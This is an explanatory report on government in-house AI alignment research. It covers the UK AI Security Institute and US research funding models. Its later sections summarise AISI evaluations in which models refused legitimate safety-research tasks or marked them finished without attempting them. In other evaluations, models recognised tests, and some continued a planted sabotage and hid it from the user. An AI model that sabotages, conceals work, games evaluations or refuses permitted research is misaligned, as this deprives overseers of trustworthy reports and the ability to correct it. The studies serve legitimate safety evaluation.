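# In-House Alignment Research at AI Safety Institutes and National Laboratories

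## What in-house alignment research is and who does it

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and how to find out when they do not. Much of it takes place inside frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Universities and nonprofits do much of the rest. A government that wants more of this research, or wants it done by people who do not work for a developer, can either hire researchers itself or pay universities, companies and nonprofits to do it.

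In practice, governments both do alignment research themselves and fund it elsewhere. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), probably the best-known public body in the field, reported in mid-2026 that it had £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and over £15 million in grants for outside research teams. The debate is therefore mostly about how much of each to do and which kinds of work belong inside government. It also depends on what counts as "alignment research" and "in-house", and neither has an obvious definition.

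### Alignment research and model testing

AISI describes its alignment work as studying how reliably AI systems behave as intended and how to improve that reliability. Alignment is one of seven examples it gives of its research areas. Others include cyber misuse, the strength of the safeguards that developers build into their models, and the influence of AI on people's views. In closely related work, which AISI calls control, researchers assume that a model may be somewhat misaligned and look for ways to oversee and contain it. Control and alignment research overlap when researchers try to detect model behaviour that nobody wanted.

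Safety institutes mostly test models, which is neither of these, and they mainly test what models can do. In a capability test, the testers might give a model a simulated company network and record how far it breaks in. An alignment evaluation also tests a particular model, but it measures whether the model tends to act against its instructions or its developer's intentions. For example, the testers might set a task that the model can finish faster by breaking a rule, and count how often it does so. The results of the two kinds of test can differ completely, because a model that is very good at hacking may never attack anything without instructions, while a weak model may cheat all the time.

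Official plans have not always distinguished between what a model can do and what it tends to do. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which set up AISI under its original name, UK ministers promised to evaluate "abilities and tendencies that might lead to loss of control". But their more detailed plan for that area covered only the abilities to deceive human operators, replicate without help and adapt when people try to intervene. Knowing that a model can deceive its operators is useful, but it does not show whether the model will do so.

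Ministers separated evaluation as a whole from what they called foundational safety research. They reasoned that tests might have fundamental limits and that governing AI well would take more than assessing its risks. They wanted the institute to do research that academia and industry could not or did not take on, including tools for checking compliance with regulation and new methods for making AI systems safer. Alignment research fits the second example, although the paper did not give it a separate programme.

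The AI Security Institute (AISI) now has an alignment team. In October 2026 its job board listed some teams under "Risks", including cyber and chemical-biological work, and others under "Solutions", including alignment and a red team (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses). The page had eight vacancies, too few to show how AISI divides its money. But the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), which summarises the institute's core activities, puts evaluations of frontier models first and research into risks such as deceptive alignment (a model that only appears to share its developer's aims) near the end.

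The distinction between testing and alignment research matters when a government decides whether to hire researchers or fund outside ones. The case for in-house testing does not automatically extend to in-house alignment research. Ministers argued in 2023 that only governments can run evaluations that touch on national security, because the testers need access to very sensitive knowledge. That is a good reason for government staff to test what a model knows about chemical weapons, but a much weaker reason for them to study why models deceive their users, since little of the knowledge needed for that research is a state secret.

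### Two legal forms of in-house laboratory

In-house research is done by the government itself, while outside research is done by others whom the government pays. American officials call these "intramural" and "extramural" research. Legal scholars usually compare ways of supporting research by who chooses the projects, when the money is committed and who ultimately pays. These criteria don't distinguish a grant programme from a government laboratory, because in both the government chooses the projects and commits taxpayers' money before the work is finished. In *Government Research*, a 2025 article in the Yale Law Journal, Traficonte distinguishes them by also asking who performs the research.

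Who does the research affects quality control. An agency that gives grants can turn down a weak proposal, and its grantees have a reason to do well because they will want another grant. A government laboratory lacks that separation between funder and researcher, so it needs another way to maintain standards.

In-house research in the United States takes two main legal forms. One is the government-owned, government-operated laboratory, where the government owns the buildings and the scientists are civil servants. The National Institutes of Health runs its own biomedical laboratories this way, as does the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that houses the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). AISI has no exact American equivalent, but it is closest to this form because it is a unit inside a government department.

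The other form is the federally funded research and development centre. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) defines it as a research centre that a contractor operates in support of a federal agency's mission. In the version most relevant here, the government owns the site, while a contractor runs the research programme and employs the researchers. Traficonte notes that the management contracts usually last five years or longer and that both sides expect to renew them. Nearly all of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories work this way, including Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. Proposals to give those laboratories a larger part in AI safety are therefore proposals for in-house research, even though the researchers would not be civil servants.

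The government directly operates only one of the 17 laboratories, the National Energy Technology Laboratory. Its managers have said that this makes it an "honest broker" of information and better at working with government on national priorities. Traficonte points out that the laboratory never explained how direct operation produces these benefits, and treats laboratories as one kind of institution whether or not the government operates them directly.

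### Why statisticians count both as in-house

Until recently, official figures counted the contractor-run centres as outside the federal government. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, which surveys federal research spending, classified each centre by its operator, which was a university, company or nonprofit. In *Reclassification of Federally Funded Research and Development Centers as Federal Intramural Performers*, Pece (2024) explains why the agency changed the classification.

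The centres were classified as part of the government sector partly because of their funding. In the 2021 fiscal year, the federal government provided $24.5 billion of their $24.9 billion in research spending, or 98.3%. Federal agencies' missions and needs also direct the centres' work, and the OECD's international standard for research statistics places non-market bodies under government control in the government sector. In a 2005 survey, centres accounting for 87% of the spending covered judged their research to be more like that of federally run laboratories than like that of industry, universities or nonprofits. Another reason was that, under an older method used in a related series, a laboratory could move from the industry category to the university category when its contract changed hands, even though its owner, funder and research stayed the same.

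Under these tests, a university AI group funded entirely by government grants can still count as outside, because it proposes its own projects and the government does not run it. A national laboratory counts as in-house because it meets both tests.

The change moved $14.8 billion into the in-house column for 2021 and brought the total there to $86.5 billion. How much it matters varies enormously by agency:

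| Federal research obligations, fiscal year 2021 ($ million) | Agencies themselves | Contractor-run centres | Outside performers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agencies | 71,665 | 14,791 | 103,695 |
| Department of Energy | 965 | 7,905 | 4,583 |
| Department of Commerce | 1,310 | 21 | 482 |
| National Science Foundation | 8 | 298 | 6,399 |

The Energy Department appeared to send more than 90% of its research outside under the old definition, but under the new one it keeps about two-thirds in-house, nearly all of it at contractor-run centres. Commerce does most of its research through its own agencies, while the National Science Foundation funds nearly all of its research through grants. A US administration that wanted alignment research could therefore choose among departments that differ widely in how much research they do themselves.

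The column for agencies includes the cost of administering contracts and grants, so it overstates how much research civil servants do themselves. Pandemic spending also raised the 2021 figures, but the split was similar a year later. Traficonte puts federal research spending in 2022 at just over $190 billion, with $86 billion spent in-house and $104 billion outside. The US government routinely does research in-house, so it would be odd to treat an in-house AI institute as an unusual experiment.

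### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023, the UK set up a Foundation Model Taskforce, later renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, and described it as the first state body dedicated to the safety of advanced AI. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, at the international summit at Bletchley Park. Ministers gave it three jobs: evaluating advanced models, driving foundational research, and passing information between governments, companies and the public. They said it would not regulate, certify any system as safe, or be responsible for decisions about release.

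In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). Officials at the OECD describe a broader mandate, with AI-enabled cyber threats added to the original work on model safety. The ministerial statement published by UK Parliament seems to describe a narrower one, with a team focused on serious risks "with security implications". Its examples are weapons development, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse material, which all involve people misusing AI rather than AI systems acting against the intentions of the people in charge of them. But AISI still listed alignment and control among its research areas in mid-2026.

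Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, responsibility for AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, in July 2026. AISI had belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up. The same reorganisation created an AI Taskforce to drive overall AI strategy. This taskforce is unrelated to the 2023 one, despite the similar name. AISI's website still named the abolished department at the end of November.

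AISI's leadership turned over within weeks. Henry de Zoete became director in August, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). He had advised the government on AI and helped set up the institute. The interim director, Adam Beaumont, returned to the intelligence agency GCHQ. Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer. He had previously led AISI's research and evaluation teams, according to his official UK government biography, *Nate Burnikell*. By 30 November, AISI was describing de Zoete and Burnikell as its "Directors" on the page for their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, left that full-time post at the end of September and became vice-chair, as the Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

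The United States followed Britain's lead by creating a US AI Safety Institute within NIST, and the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Chris Fall resigned as director in July 2026 after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*), and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In November, CAISI still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

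### Institutes in other countries

Institutes in the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore joined AISI in an International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The bodies have similar names, but their governments built them quite differently, and several have few researchers of their own, so the OECD is generous in crediting AISI as the model for the others. The table shows the arrangements at or soon after each body's founding in 2024 or early 2025, and adds the European Union's AI Office. "None known" means there was no publicly known programme.

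| Body | Own research staff | Alignment research or testing | Pays outside researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Draws on scientists at the National Research Council of Canada | Both, with alignment mainly through grants | Yes, through the research organisation CIFAR |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Small staff inside a government IT agency | Testing methods and guidance | None known |
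| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Yes, at a university centre | Mainly testing, some work on safer model design | Yes: the government funds the university centre |
| South Korea's AI Safety Institute | Yes, inside a state-funded electronics research institute | Mainly testing | None known |
| France's INESIA | None of its own; coordinates existing public bodies | Mainly testing | None known |
| EU AI Office | Technical staff, mostly in support of regulation | Testing | Yes, by contract for evaluation work |

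Singapore's institute is hard to classify because it represents the government abroad, but its researchers work at Nanyang Technological University. By the American statisticians' tests, its work would probably count as outside research. Unlike the rest, the EU AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, so it has legal powers over developers that AISI was designed not to have.

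None of the six was founded with a large in-house alignment team. Evidence on how such a team performs has to come mainly from AISI, and the American laboratories are the nearest comparison.

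## Why a government might do research itself rather than pay others

In 2022, the US government spent $86 billion on research in its own laboratories and $104 billion on outside research, of which about $50 billion went to companies, $42 billion to universities and $10 billion to nonprofits. As Traficonte points out, the government's laboratories did more federal research than any one of these groups. A split this even suggests that each arrangement is better for some kinds of work. Traficonte argues that government laboratories are best at projects that will probably fail but would matter a great deal if they succeeded, because companies and grant-funded scientists tend to avoid such projects. He bases this on studies of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, so it may not hold for AI.

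### What government laboratories do well

The first advantage Traficonte describes is scale. Livermore spent 12 years and $3.5 billion building the National Ignition Facility, a stadium-sized building where 192 lasers converge on a small target. In 2022, after some sixty years of related research at the laboratory, its scientists produced more energy from nuclear fusion than they used to start the reaction. A company would be very unlikely to pay for that. A university could not run the NIH's research hospital on grants, because the hospital treats its patients free of charge and needs a large guaranteed budget every year.

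Combining disciplines is also easier in government laboratories. Grant reviewers seem to dislike unusual combinations. Traficonte cites an analysis of 18,476 proposals to an Australian grant programme, in which the more interdisciplinary ones won funding less often, and an experiment in which reviewers gave lower marks to proposals with rare pairings of keywords. A laboratory director can put a physicist and a biologist on the same team. Livermore keeps its scientists in departments organised by expertise and lends them to projects across the site.

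The remaining advantage of in-house research is stable funding. A lead scientist in the NIH's own laboratories usually gets a fixed budget for four years and can spend it on almost any line of research. About ten outside experts then judge the work and recommend raising, cutting or keeping the budget. Grant applicants, by contrast, have to persuade reviewers before starting the work. In the mid-1980s one in-house scientist, Daniel Kastner, went looking for the gene behind an inherited fever. He had no experience with the method, and nobody had yet mapped the human genome in any detail. He thinks a grant committee would probably have turned him down, but he found the gene's location within two years.

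Much of this evidence comes from interviews with people who ran or worked in these laboratories and have reason to think well of them. Traficonte also reports that the national laboratories won a third of the awards in a leading annual technology contest between 1999 and 2019. But a count of prizes leaves out failures and costs, and he accepts that nobody has a reliable measure of what federal research adds to the economy. The case for in-house research is plausible, but it rests mostly on examples.

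Traficonte names two main drawbacks, one of which is waste. If fusion never becomes a practical source of energy, the National Ignition Facility may look like an extremely expensive mistake. He replies that laboratories that take on risky projects should fail more often than others, and that the difficulty is telling useful failures from useless ones, but he doesn't explain how to do that. Closing a weak laboratory is harder than turning down a weak proposal, but it does happen. The National Cancer Institute closed 40 of its 300 in-house laboratories between 2004 and 2008.

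The other drawback is that a new government can change a laboratory's priorities or cut its otherwise stable funding. AISI lost its parent department and CAISI lost its director in the same month of 2026. Outside researchers face the same risk, since the second Trump administration cut university grants as well as government laboratories.

### When a contract works

Traficonte compares kinds of research, while economists have approached the same choice by asking what a buyer can put in a contract. A government can usually buy something if it can describe what it wants beforehand and check what it gets. Research is often difficult to buy this way because nobody can describe a discovery before someone makes it.

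*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) analyzes what happens when a contract has gaps, using prisons as its main example. A government can write hundreds of requirements into a prison contract and still fail to foresee many situations. Whoever controls the prison decides what to do in those situations. A contractor can adopt a cheaper way to staff the prison unless the contract forbids it, while a public employee running the same prison needs the government's permission.

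In the model, the person running the service can work on cutting costs or on improving quality. A cost cut saves *c* but does damage *b* to quality. An improvement is worth *β* after its extra costs. The government and the manager can both see these amounts, but neither could prove them in court, so they can't write them into a contract. When a change needs both sides to agree, they split the gain equally.

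Government employees have a further problem. Once they have had a good idea, the government can carry out part of it with somebody else. The model uses *λ* for the share of the gain that the government can't get without that particular employee. It runs from 0, for someone whom the government can replace completely, to 1, for someone it can't replace at all. The rewards are then as follows:

| | Reward for a cost cut | Reward for an improvement |
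|---|---|---|
| Contractor | *c* | *β*/2 |
| Government employee | *λ*(*c* − *b*)/2 | *λβ*/2 |
| Society as a whole | *c* − *b* | *β* |

Suppose a cost cut saves $100,000, does $90,000 of damage and takes $20,000 worth of effort, for a net loss to society of $10,000. The contractor keeps the whole saving and bears none of the damage, so he makes the cut and gains $80,000. The employee could get at most $5,000 for it, so he doesn't make it. Now suppose an improvement is worth $100,000 and takes $40,000 worth of effort. The contractor expects to get $50,000 for it, so he makes it. An employee with a *λ* of one half expects only $25,000 and doesn't make it, although society would have gained.

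Contractors are therefore always cheaper in this model, but their work may be better or worse. In-house provision is better when the harm from cutting costs nearly equals the savings, provided that improvements matter little or the employees are hard to replace. Contractors are better when cutting costs does little harm, or when there is little to cut and public employees have weak incentives.

Hart and colleagues apply this to weapons and foreign policy. Buying weapons from private contractors makes sense because the government can specify how a weapon must perform and then test it, and because better designs matter a great deal. Contracting out foreign policy would work badly because nobody can list in advance what diplomats will need to do, and a contractor could demand more money every time the government changed its mind.

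Alignment research is hard to specify, like foreign policy, but almost all its value comes from new ideas, as in weapons design. So the theory gives no general reason to do it in-house, and the importance of new ideas favours outsiders. But a researcher who has spent years learning how particular models misbehave may be very hard to replace. That means a high *λ*, and a government employee with a high *λ* has nearly as much reason to improve the work as a contractor does.

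The model fits a company better than a university or nonprofit, because the contractor in it owns the business and keeps any savings. A university group usually can't do that, so it has less financial reason to cut corners, although its members may prefer work that makes a good paper to work that the government needs. Hart and colleagues expect competition to strengthen the case for private provision when buyers can judge quality and switch suppliers. A government that can't tell good alignment research from bad will gain little from having several suppliers.

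### Giving outsiders the same freedom

Stable funding is probably the easiest of Traficonte's advantages to offer outsiders. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American nonprofit that spends about $800 million a year on biomedical research, already does this. It picks scientists, leaves them in their universities and funds each of them for seven years without tying the money to a project. Outside experts review their work before an appointment is renewed. Traficonte describes this as the model the NIH uses for its own staff.

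There is good evidence that these terms change what scientists do. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared scientists appointed by the institute with scientists on ordinary NIH grants, which had shorter terms and more rigid plans and were harder to renew after a failure. To make the comparison fair, the economists chose grant holders who had won prestigious early-career prizes, gave more weight to those who most resembled the institute's scientists, and looked at how each group's output changed over time.

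The institute's scientists published 39% more papers than the comparison implied they otherwise would have, and 96% more papers among the most-cited 1%. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work. One would expect more of both kinds of paper if the scientists were taking bigger risks, but the increase in poorly cited papers is hard to explain if they were only working harder.

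The institute chooses people whom it expects to do brilliantly, and weighting can only correct for differences that the economists could observe. It also gives its scientists a lot of money and prestige along with their freedom, so the study can't isolate the effect of the freedom. The scientists were also biologists in established laboratories, and a young alignment researcher might use seven years of freedom very differently.

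Even so, the result weakens the argument for in-house research, because none of these scientists had to join the government. A government that wants alignment researchers to take risks could offer long, flexible grants. Traficonte would answer that governments seldom do. The NIH's main grant typically lasts five years, and former NIH director Francis Collins told him that scientists are reluctant to start a ten- or fifteen-year project when they will have little to show at the first renewal. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which pays outsiders for long and risky projects, is a well-known exception, with a budget of around $3 billion. But a government could change how it makes grants.

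Long grants would not let a government redirect the research, though. A scientist with seven years of unrestricted money could switch to an urgent problem but would not have to. Among government laboratories, the NIH mostly lets its scientists choose their research, whereas the Energy Department assigns Livermore much of its weapons work and lets staff compete for internal money to pursue their own ideas. An alignment institute that expects urgent questions from ministers would need at least some researchers who take assigned work, as Livermore's do.

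### A vaccine, a bomb and a genome

Three American projects show when these differences mattered. In early January 2020 a team led by Barney Graham and Kizzmekia Corbett, civil servants at the NIH's Vaccine Research Center, began work on a vaccine for the new coronavirus. They had studied other coronaviruses and already had funding. As soon as they had the virus's genetic sequence, they identified the protein that a vaccine should train the immune system to recognise. Moderna, a company they had worked with for years, supplied the mRNA technology to deliver it.

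With an ordinary grant, the team would have struggled to start in time. Traficonte says that money for a new line of research usually takes well over a year to arrive, and scientists generally can't move an existing grant to another project. Collins called the center "difficult to fund" with grants. The center's history is also evidence against the complaint about waste. The government set it up in the 1990s to find an HIV vaccine, and it had not found one when the pandemic began, so anyone who judged it by that goal in 2019 might have closed it.

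But the center had help making the vaccine, including mRNA technology from a company. Outside groups can also respond quickly if they already have shared, long-term funding. Traficonte notes that some research consortia, in which a funder supports several institutions together, did well during the pandemic. Having a team and money in place before the emergency seems to have mattered more than whether the researchers were civil servants.

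The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, began as contract research under the Office of Scientific Research and Development, a wartime agency led by the engineer Vannevar Bush that paid universities and companies to work on military problems. Officials moved it to the Army once they decided that it was too big for contractors alone and needed a clearer chain of command. The main change was that the Army now directed the work, much of which contractors still did. The University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory, and the chemical company DuPont built the reactors that made plutonium.

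Central direction mattered in the Manhattan Project because its parts depended on one another. In 1944 physicists at Los Alamos discovered that plutonium from the reactors would not work in the bomb they had planned, and the laboratory quickly reorganised around a different design. Under separate contracts, every supplier could have met its obligations and the government would still have had no plutonium bomb. Meanwhile, Vannevar Bush's Office of Scientific Research and Development kept contracting out other military research, successfully enough that its methods became the basis of the postwar grant system.

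The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, relied mostly on outside centres instead. Its early advocates at the Energy Department wanted to sequence all human DNA in-house, at Los Alamos, Livermore and Lawrence Berkeley. Leaders at the NIH did not want a huge central programme. They won the argument and paid several outside centres to sequence different parts of the genome. Traficonte calls the project entirely outside work, which is a slight overstatement, since the Energy Department's laboratories sequenced three of the chromosomes.

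Separate centres carried out the Human Genome Project, which cost billions of dollars, so a large budget does not by itself call for a government laboratory. The division worked because a team sequencing one chromosome needed very little from a team sequencing another. Once the teams agreed on common methods, they could combine their results at the end.

The results were also fairly easy to check in all three cases. Doctors could test the vaccine in trials, the Army could set off a bomb in the desert, and a second laboratory could sequence the same DNA. Difficulty checking the work therefore can't explain why the government kept the vaccine team and the bomb project under its own direction. Speed and coordination explain it better, and secrecy was another reason to keep tight control of the bomb. The economics of contracts and Traficonte's analysis address different problems, and a government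 deciding where to put its alignment research needs to consider both.

### Four questions to ask of an alignment task

"Alignment research" covers too many activities for one answer, so it makes more sense to ask about each task separately. Four questions follow from the theory and the cases:

1. Does the task divide into parts that separate teams can finish with little contact? If it does, a government can spread it across grants, as the NIH did with the genome.
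2. Can someone who didn't do the work check the result? If not, a contractor can cut corners without anyone noticing, and so can an employee, though an employee has less to gain from it.
3. Does the work need restricted access, for example to an unreleased model or to state secrets? Every additional organisation with access is another place from which something can leak.
4. Does it need the same team for years? A government can keep a team together with long grants, but most grants are short.

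These considerations can conflict, and they don't deserve equal weight. Restricted access can be reason enough to do research in-house, because outsiders can't do the work without that access. A need for continuity is a much weaker reason, since the Howard Hughes Medical Institute has sustained long-term research with outsiders.

One example is research on a mathematical theory of oversight. People may soon have to judge the work of AI systems that know far more than they do, and theorists want to know when that is possible. In one approach, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge, and mathematicians try to prove under what conditions the honest side wins.

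This task is easy to divide among research groups. One group can study a judge who makes random mistakes while another studies debaters with limited computing power, and each can read the other's papers. The work needs no secret information and very little equipment. Experts can check a proof, and a computer can too if the proof is written in a suitable formal language. A good theory may well take years, but a long grant can fund that work. Nearly all of these considerations favour using outside researchers, and the best mathematicians for the job are likely to be in universities already.

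A theorem can be correct but have no bearing on real AI systems because it assumes a judge or a debater that nobody could build. Checking the proof doesn't reveal this problem. A government that pays for such work therefore needs someone who understands both the mathematics and current models well enough to tell whether the assumptions are reasonable. This is a reason to employ a few experts to choose and follow the grants, but the government doesn't need to employ the people who prove the theorems.

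In an alignment evaluation of an unreleased model, testers have only a few weeks, and access to the model is necessarily restricted. One team could look for deception and another for sabotage, but a clue found by one may change what the other should look for. Experience with earlier models also helps, because a team that tested the previous version will know which of its old tests the new one has learned to recognise.

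Checking a contractor's work is the hardest part. If the testers find that the model lies, they can show the transcripts, and other people can try to reproduce them. If they find nothing, the model may be honest or they may not have looked very hard, and the report would read almost the same either way. A contractor paid a fixed fee could run fewer tests, stop early and send in a clean report without breaking its contract. This is very close to the prison example, because the cheapest way to do the job also does the most damage.

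A government could make a contractor's work easier to check by secretly training a flaw into a model and seeing whether the contractor finds it. But this requires staff who can plant a convincing flaw, and they could do the evaluations themselves. The government could also pay two contractors to test the same model separately, but that would roughly double both the price and the number of people with access to the model.

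This second task therefore favours in-house research, but not overwhelmingly. Developers can give access to private evaluators as well as governments, and the EU AI Office already buys evaluation work by contract. A nonprofit that depends on its reputation for careful testing may also have less reason to cut corners than the contractor in the economists' model. But a government can tell its own staff to drop one test and start another the same afternoon without renegotiating anything, which is very useful when a new model behaves unexpectedly.

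Many alignment tasks fall between these two. Research on how to detect deception from a model's internal activity, for example, can be split into parts fairly easily, and other people can try the method on a model they have. Whether a government should do this work itself may depend on whether the models that anyone can download are good enough for it. A university can do the work if they are, but if the behaviour appears only in the most advanced models, the access problem arises again.

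### Where physics and medicine are a poor guide

Traficonte's argument about scale depends on the premise that private companies have stopped doing very large, risky research. They used to do a good deal of it. Work at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, won ten Nobel Prizes. But from the 1980s large American companies cut back their laboratories and moved towards shorter projects. That left government to build giant lasers and particle accelerators, and scientists who wanted to use them had to join a government laboratory or work with one.

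In AI, the nearest equivalent to a particle accelerator is a frontier model together with the computers needed to train and run it, and private companies own both. Traficonte concedes in a footnote that the big technology companies may have revived private research on this scale, and for alignment this is a major exception. El Capitan, Livermore's new supercomputer, is enormous, but it mainly runs nuclear-weapons calculations, and owning it doesn't give the government a copy of anyone's frontier model.

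Scale gives governments only a limited reason to do alignment research themselves. A university can use a grant to fund a project that needs only modest computing power and an openly available model. For a project that needs the newest model and a vast number of chips, a government laboratory has to ask a company for help, just as a university does. Some projects may fall in between, too expensive for a university but possible on a government supercomputer with open models. Nobody has shown that the most important alignment questions require projects of this kind.

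Stable funding is also valuable for a different reason in AI. The NIH has followed one group of ageing volunteers since 1958, which nobody could have counted on doing with a series of short grants. An alignment team is unlikely to study the same model for even five years. It needs a secure budget mainly so that it can change direction when a new kind of model arrives, as the vaccine team did in January 2020. If an institute had guaranteed money but needed six months of approvals to start a new project, it would pay for in-house research and get little of the benefit.

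The advantage of mixing disciplines carries over better. To test whether a model would sabotage a company's software, a team might need a machine-learning researcher, a security engineer and someone who knows how people hide what they are doing at work. A government can hire all three to work together, but it can't build the model they need to study. It has to persuade or pay the developer to provide the model, or pass a law requiring the developer to do so.

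## The UK AI Security Institute's alignment teams and their findings

No law obliges developers to share models with AISI, so it depends on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). AISI has still tested several of Anthropic's Claude models for signs of misalignment before their public release, which most outside groups couldn't have done. Much of its other alignment research needed only public models or mathematics, so the case for doing that work inside government is weaker.

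### Money and teams

The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts AISI's total staff at roughly 100, which is probably too low, since AISI reports more than 100 technical staff alone. The newspaper also compares AISI's £360 million of government backing, which must cover several years, with the $10 million that CAISI was due to receive in 2026. Annual budgets make a fairer comparison. At the newspaper's exchange rate, AISI's £66 million a year is about $88 million, nearly nine times CAISI's $10 million.

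AISI is vaguer about computing power. Its *Expression of Interest*, an open job advertisement for its Red Team, promises "ample compute" but gives no figure. The published alignment experiments mostly run already trained models many times, which takes far less computing power than training a frontier model. The group doing this work may be small, since only eight people wrote AISI's two main papers on how models tend to behave.

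Two groups at AISI have "alignment" in their names. The alignment team began with theory. In March 2025 AISI wanted the team to break alignment into smaller problems and then steer universities and companies towards them, partly with grants, according to AISI's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*. *Our Research Agenda*, published that May, gives the team's own research the narrower aim of keeping AI systems honest even when they become far more capable than people.

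The team outlines the argument that a system is honest, looks for the steps that nobody can yet support, and works on those. For some steps, the researchers want an "asymptotic guarantee", a proof that if training has run its full course, the system must have a certain property. They then need other evidence that training gets that far. They start with honesty because an honest system could help with the rest of alignment research without secretly undermining it, although it could still make mistakes.

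The other group, part of the Red Team, tests models before and after release for deceptive alignment, sabotage of research and attempts to copy themselves out of their developers' computers. It also helps developers' safety teams with alignment training and monitoring. In the 2025 agenda, this kind of testing belonged to a team called Autonomous Systems, so AISI seems to have reorganised it since. The Human Influence team, which mainly studies how AI affects people, also does some alignment research.

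AISI says it prioritises severe risks that the most advanced models make worse, and solutions that a government-backed body is best placed to provide. Its May 2025 agenda listed sabotage of safety research among the topics it expected to investigate. In November it published its first results on this, from tests of three Claude models, in *Investigating models for misalignment*. A larger round followed in April 2026. Anthropic collaborated on both.

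Besides publishing its work, the Red Team reports directly to developers and to British and allied officials. AISI says it can't publish all its methods and aims because the work is sensitive, and The New York Times reports that it keeps a lot of its research private. The published studies are therefore only part of the funded work, and outsiders can't judge the quality of the rest.

### Would a model sabotage safety research?

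AI companies already use their own models for research, including safety research. A model that quietly did this work badly could make its successors more dangerous, and the developer might not notice. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) looked for this behaviour in Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5. They had each model act as a research assistant inside an AI company.

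Another copy of Sonnet 4.5 simulated the company, playing the user and inventing the result of every command. If the tested model refused to help or remarked that this looked like a test, the simulator could rewind the conversation and try again. The researchers varied the purpose of the research, the task, whether a user was present, and whether the research would change the tested model itself or a different one. In one combination, a model had to write training data meant to weaken its own tendency towards self-preservation.

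Anthropic had already released software for such tests, called Petri, but its simulations were often unconvincing, with suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results. AISI's researchers intercepted the requests that Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, sends to the company, and copied Claude Code's tools and way of working into their own version of Petri.

The researchers then tested whether models could distinguish the simulation from real use. AISI staff use Claude Code, so the researchers had real sessions for comparison. They ran similar tasks through the simulation and asked models which of two transcripts came from a test. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most scored below the 50% expected from guessing. The sabotage scenarios were easier to recognise as tests because their tasks were unusually sensitive.

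The researchers found no sabotage by any of the four models. An automated judge flagged a few transcripts, but people who read a sample of them found only false alarms. However, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help. They sometimes objected to the aim of the research, for example on the grounds that models should be able to report wrongdoing, and sometimes to taking part in their own training. When working alone, they often marked a task as finished without attempting it, and occasionally complied after a few automatic reminders.

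Refusals depended most on the purpose of the research. It made no overall difference whether the research would change the tested model or another one, which is some evidence that the models weren't refusing to protect themselves. The researchers saw the same behaviour in their own work when Sonnet 4.5 refused to help format the descriptions of their test scenarios.

The finding of no sabotage needs more caution. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before answering, and the unreleased Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. GPT-5 never mentioned this, but AISI couldn't see its reasoning, so the absence is very weak evidence that GPT-5 didn't suspect a test. A model might also sabotage research only when it was confident that it wouldn't be caught.

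In December 2025 AISI used planted flaws to compare ten ways of detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. The sabotage study by Souly and colleagues had no planted flaws to test its methods against. Without a confirmed case of sabotage to learn from, they found it hard even to tune their automated judge.

AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes the second round, in April 2026. The researchers tested four Claude models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, and pre-release versions of Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview) in 297 scenarios. Again, no model began to sabotage research on its own. The researchers also added a harder test, in which each model took over a half-finished task where the earlier steps, written by another model, already amounted to sabotage. They watched whether it corrected the problem or carried on.

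| Model | Continued the sabotage | Hid it from the user |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7% | 65% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 5–8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 3% | 5–8% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0% | – |

The last column counts cases in which a model reasoned about sabotage but presented its work as harmless. It covers only runs where the model carried on and the earlier steps included reasoning about sabotage.

A model in real use would seldom be in this position, although it could be when several models share a project. Nobody knows yet whether a model that continues sabotage is also more likely to start it. But the harder test revealed a difference between models, whereas every model scored zero on the first test. All the models could still tell the test scenarios from real use when the researchers asked them to.

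An outside group could have built most of this, since Petri is free, other customers could inspect what Claude Code sends, and a university that uses Claude Code has real sessions of its own. AISI's advantage was access to unreleased models, which it needed to report on a model before release, and to the Claude models' full reasoning, which it needed to discover that Mythos Preview's reasoning often didn't match what the model told the user. The New York Times reports that no other government body outside the United States received Mythos for safety testing. The simulation improves on a known technique, while the half-finished tasks were new.

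### How a model's surroundings change its behaviour

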